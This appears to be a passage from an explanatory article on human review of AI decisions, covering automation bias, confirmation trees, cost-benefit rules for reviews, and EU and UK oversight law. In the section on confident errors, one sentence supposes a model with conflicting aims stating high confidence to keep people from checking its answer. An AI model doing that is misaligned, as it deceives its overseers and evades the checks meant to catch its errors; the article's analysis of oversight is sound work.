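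When the AI was unsure, seeing its assessment made the radiologists less accurate than working without it. Moehring attributes this to the radiologists treating the assessment as an independent second opinion, although both opinions were based on the same X-ray. An organisation that sends uncertain cases to people should therefore test whether they do better with or without the AI's assessment, because the answer from fact-checking may not apply. The training people need may also differ, since overconfident reviewers need to learn how often they are wrong, while reviewers like these radiologists need to learn how often the AI is right.

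### What changes with a stronger model

The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, replaced GPT-4o. The estimates cover 5,000 of the statements, and Sol could search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
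| Share of cases people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the gain over full automation falls from more than two points to less than half a point, which Agarwal and colleagues call negligible. People would still decide 139 statements in every 1,000, but they would be only slightly more accurate than Sol on most of those, so their work would add just three or four right answers. At the experiment's average of 47 seconds per statement, each extra right answer would take roughly half an hour of work. If people decided every statement, they would make about 34 more errors per 1,000 than Sol would make alone.

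Nobody has tested people with Sol on this task, so the estimate uses the curve from the GPT-4o experiment. People might defer more to a model they know is better. Errors in the answer key also matter more with a strong model. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers. If that proportion held for all of Sol's apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5 per cent instead of 14, and part of what people seem to add could come from errors in the key.

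### Independent judgements and a tiebreaker

In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI each answer the question independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Neither person sees the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues found that the tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten of their datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of about 4.5 points.

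The tree did better because people rarely gave up an answer they had already chosen. In disagreements where the AI was right, a tiebreaker with no earlier answer sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, while people who had already answered sided with it 34 per cent of the time after receiving its advice.

The tree was worse at stopping the AI's errors. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker ruled against it only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received the AI's advice. But the AI was right in most disagreements. Per 100 cases, the tree gained about eight right answers where the AI was right and lost about four where it was wrong. The tree therefore suits tasks where the aim is overall accuracy, but not those where the person is there to catch rare, dangerous errors.

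The extra accuracy takes more work, because the first person has to judge every case unaided and a second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The least accurate third of people were about 17 points more accurate than with AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke their ties, but about one point less accurate when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge first and use senior doctors only for the disagreements.

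Berger and colleagues simulated these results by combining answers from people who had each worked alone. In real use, people might take less care if they know that the AI and a colleague are there to correct them.

For a much stronger AI, the tree has a more serious problem. If the two people are each right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

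ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI agree on the right answer. In the other two, only one of them is right and the tiebreaker sides with that one. It follows that the tree beats the AI alone only if

a / (1 − a) < (h / (1 − h))²

If people are right 75 per cent of the time, the tree helps only if the AI is less than 90 per cent accurate. If the AI is 99 per cent accurate, the tree helps only if people are right at least about 91 per cent of the time.

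The invented reviewer disagrees with the AI on 260 cases in 1,000. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy broke those ties and made mistakes independently of the first, the tree would get about 912 cases right, compared with 943 for the reviewer with advice and 950 for the AI alone. People who accept nearly all of a strong model's advice, as this reviewer does, are already close to the best policy, and the tree would make them less accurate.

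### Confident errors

If an organisation automates the cases where the AI is confident, nobody will see the AI's confident errors. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. It is confident in 900 cases and gets 18 of them wrong, and it is unsure in the other 100 and gets 32 of them wrong. If people decide the 100 uncertain cases and get 75 right, the total rises to 957. But 18 of the 43 remaining errors are in cases nobody reviewed, so they would remain even if people got all 100 uncertain cases right. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, routing uncertain cases to people also raised accuracy, with the same limitation.

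The hybrid confirmation tree has a similar problem. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the tree accepts it without consulting a second person.

Good calibration doesn't remove the risk, because calibration is an average over many cases. An AI could be right on 98 per cent of its confident cases overall but only 60 per cent of those involving a newly approved drug. Its confidence may also be no help in predicting the errors that matter most, as in the deception transcripts that Xu and colleagues tested. A model whose aims conflicted with its user's could state high confidence in an answer to keep people from checking it.

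An organisation can reduce the risk by choosing some of the cases that people decide by type, as well as by the AI's confidence. In the nursing experiment that AI Frontiers describes, the algorithm did poorly on some routine cases that nurses handled easily without it. When nurses saw its misleading predictions, they got those cases wrong too. If a hospital knows of such a group of cases, it can send them all to nurses and hide the prediction, however high the AI's confidence.

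The organisation should also check a random sample of the automated cases. If experts establish the right answers to 300 of them and find no AI errors, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The sample could still miss a problem with a rare type of case, so new and unusual types need separate, larger samples.

### When a review is worth keeping

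A review that lowers accuracy can still be worth keeping if missed errors do enough harm, but the cost of the reviewing itself also counts. With that cost included, a review is worth having if

pdL > (1 − p)fM + k

As before, p is the AI's error rate, and the reviewer changes a share d of its errors and a share f of its right answers. L is the harm from a missed error, M is the harm from a wrong override, and k is now the cost of reviewing one case, with L, M and k in the same units. The left side is the harm the review prevents per case, and the right side is the harm it causes plus its cost.

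Suppose p is 1 per cent, d is 40 per cent, f is 0.5 per cent, L is 1,000, M is 100 and k is 2. The review prevents harm of 4 per case (0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000), causes harm of about 0.5 (0.99 × 0.005 × 100) and costs 2. The net benefit is about 1.5 per case, so the review is worth keeping even though it fails the accuracy break-even condition. In every 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects four errors and spoils about five right answers, which lowers accuracy from 99 to about 98.9 per cent.

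With the other figures unchanged, the review is no longer worthwhile if the reviewer catches less than about 25 per cent of errors, or if the AI's error rate falls below about 0.6 per cent. An organisation therefore needs to repeat the calculation after every model upgrade. It should also run the calculation at both ends of the confidence interval for d. A test showing only that reviewers catch between 20 and 60 per cent of errors can't settle whether this review is worthwhile.

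The organisation should estimate the harms as carefully as the rates. L should be the average harm of the errors that reviewers catch. If they correct wrong dates but miss overdoses, using the average harm of all the AI's errors will make the review look far too valuable. For a doctor, M may include the legal risk of contradicting the AI. If reviewing cases keeps staff skilled enough to take over when the AI fails, the organisation should count that as a benefit too.

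The same rule can show which cases to review. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases belong to a recognisable type that contains eight of the AI's ten errors, and that d and f are the same for every case.

| | All 1,000 cases | The 100 riskier cases | The other 900 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Harm prevented | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
| Harm from wrong overrides | 495 | 46 | 449 |
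| Cost of review | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Net benefit | 1,505 | 2,954 | −1,449 |

Reviewing only the riskier cases nearly doubles the net benefit and takes a tenth of the work, but the organisation has to accept that nobody will look for the two errors among the other 900 cases.

The rule compares a review only with no review. A second AI or a simple automated check might catch more errors at lower cost, so an organisation should apply the same calculation to these options before it keeps the human review.

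### What the law requires

An organisation may have to keep a human reviewer even when the calculation favours dropping the review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any situation and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names.

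Article 14 requires a person to review every output only in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control. Unlike the people in a hybrid confirmation tree, they check an answer that the AI has already given.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help with monitoring live use.

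These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

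Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming automation bias in the Act. But awareness of the bias may do little to prevent it. Skitka told her students that their aid was imperfect, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. The Act's Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and AI Frontiers criticises it for not examining how AI changes people's decisions.

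Data-protection law applies a different test, which is whether a person really took part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with limited exceptions, fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A proposed reform would instead have permitted these decisions under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that human intervention could then become a formality. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states later dropped the change.

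The UK has already moved in that direction. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can make such decisions more freely than before, but they must tell the people affected and let them object, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

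The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that meaningful human involvement has to be "active and not just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the training to understand the system and the authority to change its decision, and has to consider the relevant information before the decision takes effect. A reviewer who approves a case in seconds without opening the file would probably fail this test.

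The guidance also says spot checks aren't enough, because some decisions would go unchecked. If a lender automates its confident loan decisions and audits a sample, the unaudited decisions are still solely automated. The lender may be allowed to do this, but it has to provide the legal safeguards. A hybrid confirmation tree should be easier to defend, since every final answer matches the independent judgment of at least one person.

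### Whether a required reviewer protects people

The case against requiring a reviewer is that it may reassure people without making them safer. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, compares two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment. One lets the AI decide, and the other has doctors review its plans. Many patients would trust the second hospital more, but if its doctors approve everything, patients in both get the same treatment. The article finds strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the AI's risks. A patient who believes a doctor has checked the plan may also be less likely to question it.

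One argument for requiring a review is that the organisation making the decision may not bear all the harm from its errors. In the worked example, the review is worthwhile because a missed error does harm of 1,000. If the organisation bore only half of that harm, the review would cost it about 2.5 per case and prevent only 2 per case in harm to it. The organisation would then save money by dropping the review, even though the review is worthwhile when harm to everyone is counted.

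A reviewer may also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as explaining decisions and taking responsibility for them. According to In-Mind, these benefits can be real, but only if the reviewer understands the decision and can change it. For example, a doctor who can't explain the AI's plan gives the patient no more explanation than the AI would.

Appeals may provide some of this protection with less reviewing. People who contest a decision often have information the AI lacked, so a reviewer who hears only appeals will probably find more errors per case than one who checks every decision. But that reviewer will miss errors that nobody has a reason to contest. For example, an applicant who is wrongly granted a loan they can't repay probably won't appeal.

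When the AI is much stronger than the reviewer, the critics have the stronger argument about accuracy. That is a reason to be sceptical of requirements that only put a person in the process, but not of requirements that test what the person does. The UK's criteria come closer to such a test than a duty to be aware of automation bias does, but they cover the reviewer's training, authority and conduct, not how many errors the reviewer catches. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also reports that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. A regulator that wanted firmer evidence could ask for results from tests with planted errors, including how often reviewers overrode correct answers.
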